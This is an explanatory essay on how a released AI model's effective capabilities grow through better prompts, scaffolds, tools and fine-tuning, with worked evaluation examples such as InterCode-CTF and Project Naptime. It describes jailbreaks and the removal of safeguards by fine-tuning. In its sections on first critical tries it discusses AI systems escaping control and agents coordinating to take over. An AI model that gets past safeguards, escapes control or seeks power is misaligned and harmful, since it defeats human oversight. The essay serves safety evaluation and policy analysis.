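# How a released AI model can become dangerous later through better prompts, tools, scaffolds and further training

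## What a released model consists of and what can be added to it

An AI model can become more capable after it is released. Developers usually test their strongest models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They run those tests with the prompts, software and computing power they have at the time. After release, other people write better instructions for the model, connect it to tools, let it work longer on each problem or train it further, and it starts to succeed at tasks it used to fail. If some of those tasks are dangerous, a model that tested below a danger threshold may later cross it.

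Most of the models in question are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Such a model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights over a vast quantity of examples to improve the network's output. The developer ends up with a very large file of weights and the code to run the model. The largest model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights.

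### From base model to release

Companies disclose little about how they build their most advanced models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters (weights and similar learned numbers).

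In pre-training, the network first processed 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and other sources. It then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on another 100 billion that included many long documents, so that it could handle longer texts. All this took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. The result was a base model, meaning a network that has completed only the first and most expensive part of training. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind.

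Post-training, which covers all training after the base model, took about nine days. The team first trained the base model on worked examples with long written-out reasoning (supervised fine-tuning). It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning). Finally, it had the model attempt problems and rewarded good answers, many of which a program could check (reinforcement learning). The result was Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team also made a model from the same base that answers without writing out its reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues say they designed the base model so that post-training could easily elicit abilities such as reasoning and tool use, which means they expected much of the ability to be there already in some form.

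The whole run lasted about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. At the same rental price, the extra run would have cost about $226,000, roughly a twelfth of the original cost, and it needed no new base model. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the base model had scored 43.8%. The team used different test suites for base and finished models, so the difference only loosely indicates what post-training added.

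Commercial developers follow the same order at a larger scale. DeepSeek pre-trained the largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, post-trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and then trained a single model to imitate them all, a technique called distillation. Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of the recent improvement has come from post-training and from computing used when the model runs.

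### What release fixes and what it leaves open

A model's weights are fixed at release, and running the model (inference) doesn't change them, however many people use it. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing models, describes the bare model as answering one prompt and stopping, with no loop and no memory between calls. Almost everything else that determines what a user gets out of the model lies outside the weights.

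The prompt is the text the model receives, and anyone can rewrite it. Tools are programs that the model's output can trigger, such as a web search, a calculator or a command line. The scaffold is the program around the model that, in a loop, feeds it context, runs its tool calls and returns the results to it. Many engineers call it a "harness". When the distinction matters, some engineers and the glossary use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the software that runs the loop.

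Inference compute is the computing used to run a model rather than train it. The most common way to use more is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before its answer. DeepSeek's V4 models have a setting for this. When allowed to reason for longer, the smaller V4 model, with 284 billion parameters, performs comparably to the 1.6-trillion-parameter one on reasoning tasks. It still trails on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks, so extra computing only partly makes up for smaller size. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that a model's effective capabilities, roughly the best it can do with the methods and budget a user has, can change after its initial development.

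Fine-tuning does change the weights. It continues training from the released weights and produces a modified model at a small fraction of the original cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the techniques known at the time and estimated that the computing cost of fine-tuning was typically less than 1% of that of the initial training. The extra Olmo run cost more than that, as long reinforcement learning runs tend to do. Davidson and colleagues use "post-training enhancements" for everything that improves a model after its initial training, including prompts and scaffolds, whereas developers use "post-training" more narrowly for a stage of training.

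### One turn of an agent loop

A model in a scaffold that lets it act repeatedly is an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user has a small program that averages a list of numbers. It fails a test because it crashes when the list is empty, and the user asks the agent to fix it.

1. The scaffold builds the context, the whole text that the model will receive. In Codex this includes general instructions, a description of each tool (one of them runs commands on the user's computer), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request.
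2. The scaffold sends the context to the model, and the model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call. Here it returns a request to run the program's tests.
3. The model cannot run anything itself. The scaffold reads the request, runs the tests and captures the result, which is one failure caused by a division by zero.
4. The scaffold appends the request and the result to the context and sends the longer text back. The model's next outputs are a request to open the file, a request to insert two lines that deal with an empty list, and a request to run the tests again. Each of them goes through the same cycle.
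5. All the tests pass. With that result in the context, the model returns an ordinary message about the repair and no further tool request. The scaffold shows the message to the user, and the loop ends.

Bolin counts everything from the user's request to the final message as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. Each tool call adds to the context, but every model has a context window, which limits how much text the model can handle in one call. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

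The weights stay the same throughout this process, but without the loop the model would have had to guess at the fault from the user's description and could not have checked the repair. The details of the scaffold also matter, such as which tools it offers, what it keeps when it shortens the history, and when it ends an attempt. According to Hugging Face, two products built on the same model can feel completely different to use because their makers chose these details differently.

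### Tests for dangerous abilities

An evaluation is a systematic test of a model or of a system built on it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the parts of an evaluation in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a problem with defined inputs and a criterion of success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers run several trials because the output varies between runs. A grader is whatever scores the attempt. For the broken averaging program, the grader could rerun the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, also grades repairs by running tests, and a repair counts only if the failing tests now pass and the others still do.

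A dangerous-capability evaluation uses the same setup to test abilities that could cause serious harm. Some evaluations consist of expert-level questions. Others are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find information hidden behind the defences of a practice computer system. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, for instance with only an internet search, and the difference between their results measures what the model adds. All of these tests aim to measure ability rather than willingness. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often place filters around them, so a refusal in a test doesn't show what the model could do if someone got past those safeguards. Testers therefore need to work at getting the best performance out of a model, which the field calls elicitation. When they test an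 agent, the score measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic notes.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer, regulator or analyst judges that serious harm becomes possible without further safeguards. Once a threshold is set, a model's score can be a reason to act. Companies write these thresholds into what Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, typically as if-then commitments to take stated measures if a model reaches a stated level. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

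A threshold can matter even when nobody is sure a model has reached it. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Who can add what to a model depends on how the developer releases it. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through a chat page or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. For Olmo 3, an open-weight model, the developer also published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights, so others can start again from any stage of training.

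| What someone wants to change | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Any user, alongside the provider's own instructions | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Tools and scaffold | The provider, and any customer with access to the programming interface | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Inference compute | The user, within the provider's limits and prices | Anyone, as far as their hardware allows |
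| Weights | The provider, and customers only if it offers them fine-tuning | Anyone with enough hardware to train it |
| Safeguards | The provider, for all users at once | Anyone, on their own copy |

A customer can build an entirely new agent around a hosted model by writing their own program to call it. When Codex calls a model on OpenAI's servers, for example, the server arranges the prompt and supplies one system message, but the program on the user's computer supplies the instructions and the list of tools. The provider still controls the weights, can monitor how customers use them and can change the safeguards for everyone in one step.

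The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone with a copy of the old one switch to it. Bengio and colleagues also say that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, for example by fine-tuning on harmful material.

### An early example: step-by-step prompting in 2022

In the spring of 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google tested text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 series model that OpenAI already offered to customers. OpenAI hosted the model, so the researchers could change little besides the text they sent. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when they placed the words "Let's think step by step" where the answer should begin, the model wrote out its reasoning. They then sent this reasoning back in a second query that asked for the final answer. The method therefore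 included a very simple scaffold, and it used more inference compute than a direct answer.

The added sentence raised text-davinci-002's share of correct answers from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. An earlier GPT-3 model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this kind of problem had reached 33% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples with written-out reasoning raised text-davinci-002's scores further, to 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. The same added sentence produced gains of similar size in Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters.

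The effect depended on the task, the size of the model and the exact wording. Kojima and colleagues found little or no improvement on two sets of easier arithmetic problems, none on commonsense questions, and hardly any with small models. They tried sixteen phrasings on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" did best, the shorter "Let's think" reached 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored about the same as no added sentence. They left open how to find better phrasings automatically.

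## The argument stated premise by premise

A tester who measured text-davinci-002's arithmetic a week before Kojima and colleagues tried adding their sentence to the prompt would have reported a much lower score as the model's ability. The argument that a released model can become dangerous later depends on this difference between the score a tester gets and the best score the model can reach.

### Effective capability and what a test measures

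An exact definition of effective capability needs a few symbols. Let M stand for a model's released weights and e for an elicitation method. A method here means a complete recipe, including the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the amount of inference compute and any fine-tuning, so two techniques used together count as a separate method. S(M, e) is the average score on a fixed set of tasks when someone runs M with method e. E(t) is the set of methods that people know at time t, and c(e, t) is what method e costs at that time. For an actor with budget b, effective capability is

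C(M, t, b) = max { S(M, e) : e in E(t) and c(e, t) ≤ b }

In words, it is the highest score over all methods known at time t that cost no more than b.

The definition would be useless without the budget, because someone with unlimited money could replace every weight in M through further training, and all models would then have the same effective capability. Li and Liu (2026) address a different form of this problem in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, including a perfect answer to a question far beyond its ability, so the range of text it could conceivably produce is a poor measure of its capability. They therefore use the model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets.

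Effective capability cannot fall as long as the weights and methods remain available at the same price or less. Every recipe that someone could use last year is still available this year, and adding new recipes cannot lower the best score already achievable. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at some tasks, but anyone who kept the original weights can go back to them. Effective capability can fall if a provider shuts down a hosted model or if rising computing prices push a recipe over budget. The argument also assumes a fixed set of tasks. If software makers repair the flaws an attacker would need, the model's old score stays the same but implies less danger.

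A tester who uses one method, e₀, within the budget obtains S(M, e₀), which cannot exceed the maximum and is therefore a lower bound on it. A high score can show that a model is above a capability threshold, but a low score alone cannot show that it is below. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation method is only a claim about a test set-up. The lower bound also holds only if the score is correct, and the reported score can be too high if the answers leaked into the training data or the grader was too lenient.

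The elicitation gap at a later time t is the difference between C(M, t, b) and the score from the test. With t₀ as the time of the test, it splits into two parts:

C(M, t, b) − S(M, e₀) = [C(M, t₀, b) − S(M, e₀)] + [C(M, t, b) − C(M, t₀, b)]

The first bracket is what the testers missed at t₀, and a more thorough test could have reduced it. The second is growth since then. Testers can try to forecast that growth but cannot measure it at t₀, because it depends on methods that nobody has yet or can yet afford.

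### An invented example

Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of some dangerous ability, below the developer's threshold of 50. Over the next sixteen months, people publish three modest improvements.

| Months after release | Best recipe so far | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The testers' own prompt and scaffold | 40 | $2 |
| 5 | The same with a better prompt | 43 | $2 |
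| 11 | Better prompt and better scaffold | 47 | $5 |
| 16 | Better prompt, better scaffold and longer reasoning | 51 | $30 |

The prompt adds three points, and the scaffold and the longer reasoning add four each. Any two of them together bring the model to 48 at most. A developer who tried each technique separately on the original set-up would get scores of 43, 44 and 44, and might conclude that there were still six points to spare.

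The date of the crossing also depends on who is using the model. At month 16, someone who can spend only $20 per task still gets 47. If computing then becomes a third cheaper, the last recipe costs $20 and the same person gets 51 without any new invention.

The example assumes that gains add up, but they may not. A better scaffold might already do much of what the better prompt does, in which case the total could stop at 49. Techniques can also reinforce each other. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers had combined several enhancements for greater benefit, but considered it unclear how much improvement combining them could provide in total.

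### The premises and what follows from them

The full argument has five premises:

1. Dated tests: developers test a model with the methods of their day.
2. Improving methods: people find better or cheaper methods after release.
3. Sufficient gains: the combined gains can exceed the distance between the tested score and the threshold.
4. Unseen crossing: nobody sees effective capability pass the threshold when it happens.
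5. No recall: nobody can take back the weights of an open-weight model.

The premise that a test reflects only the methods available when it was run is close to a truism. The premise that those methods improve is a claim about history and incentives. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but Davidson and colleagues point out that many more can afford to enhance one. A developer therefore cannot easily know who is working on its model or how.

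Most of the dispute is about the sufficient gains premise. The word "can" makes it easy to accept in a weak form, since some model is surely close to some threshold. A decision about a particular model needs a stronger form that specifies the size of the gains and the model's distance from the threshold. The improvements in the example would matter much more to a model at 45 than to one at 10, where they would matter very little. Researchers often express gains as compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement.

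The premise that a model crosses the danger threshold unseen requires only that people find out late, which is likely when the threshold is vague. The premise that weights cannot be recalled applies to stolen or leaked weights as well as published ones. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could apply to obtain. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

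| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| The score before release is only a lower bound on what the model can do later | Dated tests |
| A model that tested below the threshold can later be above it | Dated tests, improving methods, sufficient gains |
| People may go on relying on safeguards that they chose for a weaker model | The same three and unseen crossing |
| Nobody can undo the crossing once it has happened | The same three and no recall |
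| Harm can start before anyone responds and continue after they do | All five |

Someone who rejects the premise that a model can cross the danger threshold unnoticed, perhaps because they expect good monitoring, still faces a problem with open weights. Even if everyone knew that a downloadable model had crossed the threshold, copies would remain in circulation. Late discovery is also harmful with a hosted model, but the provider can still act on it. The problem is worst when the crossing goes unnoticed and the model can't be recalled, since, as Anderljung and colleagues observe, people may learn how important it was to keep a model from spreading only after it has spread.

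These conclusions alone are not enough to predict harm. Somebody must also want to use the ability, or the model must act harmfully on its own. The model must also offer something people could not already get elsewhere. If another available model passed the same threshold a year earlier, this one passing it may make little difference.

### Four cases that look alike

If a released model does something dangerous that its tests did not show, four things may have happened, and they require different responses.

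The ability may have been present at release but missed by the test, in which case the remedy is a better test. Li and Liu describe behaviours in the "tail" of a model's distribution, which rarely appear in a single attempt but do appear under repeated sampling. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries it a few times will almost certainly record a failure. Someone with 3,000 attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer has a 95% chance of getting one.

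Alternatively, no affordable method at the time could have reached the ability, and a later method did so with the same weights. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that uses other models, released after it, as tools. Kojima's prompt is harder to classify. It cost almost nothing and would have worked on the day of release, so in hindsight the ability seems to have been there all along. Under the definition above, however, the method did not belong to E(t) until somebody knew of it. The prompt still differs from the later tools because a thorough tester might have found it by chance at release, when those tools did not yet exist.

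Later training may also have added the ability. The fact that training took place does not settle this, because training can also make an existing behaviour more frequent. Li and Liu show how this works for a common kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers and incurs a penalty for moving away from its starting point. For two possible answers a and b, the ideal outcome of such training is

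log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

where p is the probability of an answer before training, q its probability afterwards, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Take the model that is right once in 1,000 attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.2, the trained model would be right about 13% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would be right about 96% of the time. The jump looks like a new ability, but the patient user with 3,000 attempts already had it.

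Li and Liu call this elicitation and reserve "capability creation" for training that brings new behaviours within practical reach, for example through search, tool use or data from a stronger model. Safety testers usually use "elicitation" more broadly, to cover any fine-tuning that raises the score. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique measure and depends on the budget, so the line between surfacing an ability and adding one moves as computing gets cheaper. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formalises the same distinction and calls it essential for capability evaluation. For a developer, a more determined test could have revealed an ability already within the model's reach, whereas an ability that comes from new data depends on what others later train the model on.

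Finally, someone may merely have removed a refusal. The model could already do the task, but its developer had trained it to decline. Effective capability stays the same if the original testers worked around the refusals, as they should have. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. As Anthropic understood it, the trigger was a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that essentially asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The two sides had no shared way to measure how much ability the jailbreak added. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that scores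 a jailbreak zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time with a comparable set-up.

Riegler and colleagues also show how easily people credit a model with work done by its scaffold. In one test, a system built around a small model with 1.2 billion parameters found all nine planted software weaknesses. Without the hand-made components, the model found none by the stricter measure and two by the looser one. S(M, e) would be the full score in the first set-up. To learn what the model contributes, a tester has to run the same scaffold with a weaker model or with none.

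### Is a heavily fine-tuned derivative still the same model?

There is no clear point at which further training turns a model into a different one. Most people would call it the same model after a few hours of fine-tuning, but training as long as the original run could leave little of the original weights. Shevlane and colleagues suggest measuring the change by the amount of additional training as a percentage of the original, or by the improvement on important benchmarks. These measures can disagree, because a short run on well-chosen data sometimes produces a large improvement.

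Training on data from other models complicates the matter further. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues list the result, Alpaca, as an example of how capabilities spread. Alpaca's weights were derived from LLaMA's, but it also learned from the OpenAI model's answers.

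The argument doesn't need a rule for deciding whether a derivative is still the same model if we ask instead how much the release saved the person who built it. For example, the extra training that produced Olmo 3.1 Think would have cost only about a twelfth as much as the original run. Someone who started from the released weights therefore avoided most of the expense, so the result can fairly be counted as a consequence of the release. If the extra training had cost as much as building an equally capable model from scratch, the release would have contributed little. The same derivative can still count as a new model when deciding what to evaluate. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a developer who substantially changes its own model could repeat the whole evaluation process.

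### Where the argument comes from

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes described how tests for dangerous abilities could guide decisions about training and release. They listed "capability overhang" as one limit of such tests, meaning abilities a model has that the research community does not know about. Their example was GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed how much step-by-step prompting could improve it. They concluded that evaluation would often have to continue after deployment and that developers should be able to adjust or end a deployment at any time.

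Two months later Anderljung and colleagues called the later gains "post-deployment enhancements", defined as modifications made to AI models after initial deployment. Their examples were fine-tuning, step-by-step prompting, external tools, automated searches for better prompts, and programs that build a model into a larger system. They cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer must deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do.

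Anderljung and colleagues also applied the idea to regulation. If a risk assessment found no severe danger but left notable uncertainty about later enhancements, the developer might restrict who could receive the weights and monitor the model for a period, perhaps twelve months. If no clear evidence of severe risk had emerged by then, the model could lose its provisional status. A time limit makes sense if most gains come early, but people will keep finding new methods after a year, so the limit needs its own evidence. Anderljung and colleagues also recognised that updates to a deployment may be possible only before the model has proliferated.

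### The first critical try

A separate argument concerns AI systems that act against people on their own. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", because an unaligned system operating at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. That try is the first time a system operates at that level, which need not be during a training run or at release.

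In the simplest version of the idea in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024), the first critical try begins when an AI system could first kill or disempower all humans if it chose to. From then on, people's safety depends on what the system chooses rather than on what it can do. Carlsmith adds that people will not necessarily know when this moment has come. He also stresses that they can learn from lesser failures beforehand, and that engineers have sometimes succeeded at a hard task the first time after practising in similar but safer conditions, as with the Moon landing.

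Others doubt that there will be any such moment. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a commentary on a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that capabilities have grown continuously and that current evidence does not support a distinct "before" and "after". In a review of the same book, which *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes and disputes, Collier infers from continuous progress that people will have more than one try. Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) with the example of the German invasion of France in 1940. The troops crossed the border battalion by battalion, but France still had no time to rebuild its defences. The underlying disagreement is about how much people can learn from weaker systems, and continuity alone does not settle it. Gradual progress gives attentive observers more chances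 to notice a problem, but it also makes it harder for them to tell when they have passed the threshold, because there is no sudden jump to mark it.

If the critical try can come after release, developers may be looking for it at the wrong time. They concentrate their tests, staff and decisions on the weeks before launch, but the model might not become dangerous until months later, when a customer connects it to a new scaffold and lets it run for longer than anyone has before.

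For misuse by people, "critical" must have a weaker meaning. Most attacks would leave survivors who could learn from them, so there is no single try in Yudkowsky's sense. But access may be irreversible. When an open-weight model crosses a threshold, everyone with a copy and the new method gains the ability, including people the developer would never have accepted as customers. The provider of a hosted model can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model if it learns that the model has crossed the threshold.

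When a model acts on its own, the evidence that it behaves well comes from a weaker system than the one later in use. The developer observed the model with certain tools and a certain amount of time to reason. A later scaffold puts the same weights into new situations, with more ways to act and perhaps a real chance of escaping control. *AGI Ruin* argues that some alignment problems will appear only at such higher levels of capability. But because the weights have not changed, earlier observations may carry over better than they would to a newly trained model. Further training removes that advantage, since it can change the model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

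Carlsmith also considers the possibility that a group of AI agents might take over by coordinating, or might disempower people by seeking power separately within a short period, even if no single agent could do so alone. Such a group could become dangerous as more copies run in more important places, even if each model's test scores are the same as at release.

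## Gains from prompts, tools and scaffolds with the weights unchanged

A scaffold can change only the text a model receives and what happens to the text it produces. This can still raise the model's score a lot, because a model without a scaffold often fails for reasons that have little to do with its reasoning ability. It may lack a fact, lose track of an earlier result or have no way to tell that its answer is wrong.

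### What a scaffold makes up for

A model on its own has only the information in its weights and prompt. A scaffold can look up what is missing, such as the contents of a user's private files or events after training ended, and add it to the context. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave five models a keyword search over about half a million solved mathematics problems, and the models' average score on 200 new olympiad-level problems rose from 34.1% to 37.5%. The missing information can also be an explanation of the task. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a set of security exercises, and it scored 0.26 out of 1. When they added a sentence explaining what the exercises required, the score rose to as much as 0.72.

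Models also make mistakes in tasks that need exact answers, such as long calculations or converting a number to binary. With a suitable tool, the model writes a few lines of code and an ordinary program computes the result. In 2023 developers often had to fine-tune a model before it could use tools well. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters that could call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on mathematics and factual questions. Before release, developers now train many models to call tools, so a user can add a new tool by describing it in the prompt and connecting the program.

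A model keeps nothing between calls, but a scaffold can give it external memory. The original agent for InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, received only its last five actions and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters, so it soon lost its early discoveries. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave their agent the full history, with up to 3,500 characters per result. When the history no longer fits in the context window, a scaffold can keep notes in files that the agent can reopen.

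A model that writes a whole solution in one go can spoil it with a single bad part, and it has to choose an approach before it reaches the difficult parts. Splitting the task helps with both problems. Parsel, another system that Davidson and colleagues describe, breaks a programming problem into descriptions of small functions, writes several versions of each, and searches for a combination that passes the tests. Its pass rate was 75% higher than that of models that wrote whole programs directly.

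Checking and retrying, as in the repair of the averaging program, helps when a model cannot tell whether its answer works. *InterCode* (2023), the paper that introduced the exercises, describes hacking as trial and error, since neither people nor agents can usually solve such a challenge in a single attempt. Retrying works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. A scaffold can also have the model generate many independent answers and keep one that passes, but the gain then depends mostly on how much computing the user will pay for.

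A scaffold can run several copies of a model with separate contexts and different roles, such as planner, worker and reviewer. This helps because a model tends to stay with its first idea within a single line of reasoning. Glazunov and Brand ran independent attempts because they found it very inefficient to have a model weigh several hypotheses within one attempt. Extra copies cost money because they use more compute. According to Davidson and colleagues, one agent that searched through many lines of reasoning used about 80 times as much inference compute as a simple prompt on a programming benchmark.

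### Why small improvements matter in long tasks

Any one of these techniques may make a single step only slightly more reliable, but an agent's task can take dozens of steps. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the whole task, the chance of finishing is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 30 steps | Length at which the chance is about half |
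|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 21% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 55% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 69 steps |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 98% removes four-fifths of the errors and makes success on a 30-step task about thirteen times as likely. Raising it from 80% to 90% increases the chance of completing all 30 steps from 0.1% to only 4%, a change that a tester with a few dozen trials could easily miss. A score near zero on a long task is therefore weak evidence that the model is far from succeeding.

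The formula assumes that steps are independent, meaning that the chance of success at one step does not depend on what happened at the others. It also assumes that the agent can never recover from an error. Suppose instead that the scaffold notices nine out of ten failures and allows one retry, which again succeeds 90% of the time. The reliability of a step becomes

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.981

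and the chance of completing 30 steps rises from 4% to about 56%, although the model is no better at any step than before.

Recovery helps less when the retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt. If only 30% of retries succeed, the success rate in the example is 92.7% per step and about 10% overall. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, saw agents repeat the same command over and over. On a set of programming tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one, so failing agents typically kept working without making progress. An agent also cannot recover from an action that it cannot undo.

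Failures may also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of its tasks and 80% of steps right in the other half. Its average reliability is 90% per step, but it completes about 50% of 30-step tasks, compared with 4% if it were 90% reliable on every step of every task. A scaffold would then raise the score only if it helped with the steps the model gets wrong in the harder half.

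### The InterCode-CTF results

InterCode-CTF contains 100 exercises from a hacking competition for secondary-school students. In the original 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 exercises they considered usable (about 30%). That September, Abramovich and colleagues reported that an agent had solved 72 of the 100 with a scaffold that let it operate interactive programs. Three months later, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research reported 81 of 85 solved (95%) with a simpler scaffold.

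The rise from 29% to 95% within nine months doesn't measure the effect of scaffolds alone, because the teams used different models and left out different exercises. Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in both the old scaffold and their own, which gives a much cleaner comparison. In their scaffold, the agent wrote out its reasoning before each action, made a plan partway through and had more software available. Their main version used a second model, o1-preview, to make the plan.

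| Set-up | Attempts per exercise | Actions per attempt | Solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold, GPT-4o | 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Old scaffold, GPT-4o | 10 | 10 | 43 |
| New scaffold, GPT-4o throughout | 5 | 30 | 79 |
| New scaffold, o1-preview for planning | 5 | 30 | 81 |
| The same with fewer actions | 5 | 10 | 77 |

With the same model, the new scaffold solved 36 more exercises than the old one did in ten attempts. The larger number of actions explains little of this gain. The version limited to ten actions still solved 77 exercises, with half as many actions in total as the old scaffold had over ten attempts.

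The model might also have seen the answers in training. Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit answers without working on the exercises, and it got nine right. They considered seven of those easy, but could not rule out that some of the exercises were in the training data. Any memorised answers would be in the weights, however, and so available in both scaffolds. Possible memorisation therefore casts more doubt on the final score of 95% than on the difference between the old scaffold and the new.

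### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding flaws in small programs. Its developers concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. The tests gave a model the source code and asked for an answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning and no chance to try anything out. Glazunov and Brand thought this unrealistically difficult and ran some of the tests in Project Naptime, a scaffold with tools modelled on those of a human security researcher. The agent could look through the code, run calculations and observe the program as it ran, and the scaffold checked every proposed solution automatically. These are the scores on one group of tests, where 1 is a perfect score:

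| Model | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

With 20 attempts in each setup, GPT-4 Turbo scored five times as high in Naptime as it did with the original prompt. Google's headline figure was a twentyfold increase, from 0.05 to 1.00, because it compared a single attempt in Meta's paper with 20 attempts in Naptime. A Naptime attempt could take up to 16 steps, so it used more computing than a single prompt. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo did far better in one Naptime attempt than in 20 attempts with the original prompt.

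GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complicated set of tools, because it has to chain many tool calls without a mistake. If so, a scaffold that doesn't help one model may greatly help a slightly better one.

On a second group of tests, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.42 to 0.76, again at 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of these tests had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed, the scores were 0.32 and 0.55, so about a third of the apparent gain had come from it. They also warned that such tools needed substantial progress before they could help security researchers in their daily work.

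### Fixed models in 2025 and 2026

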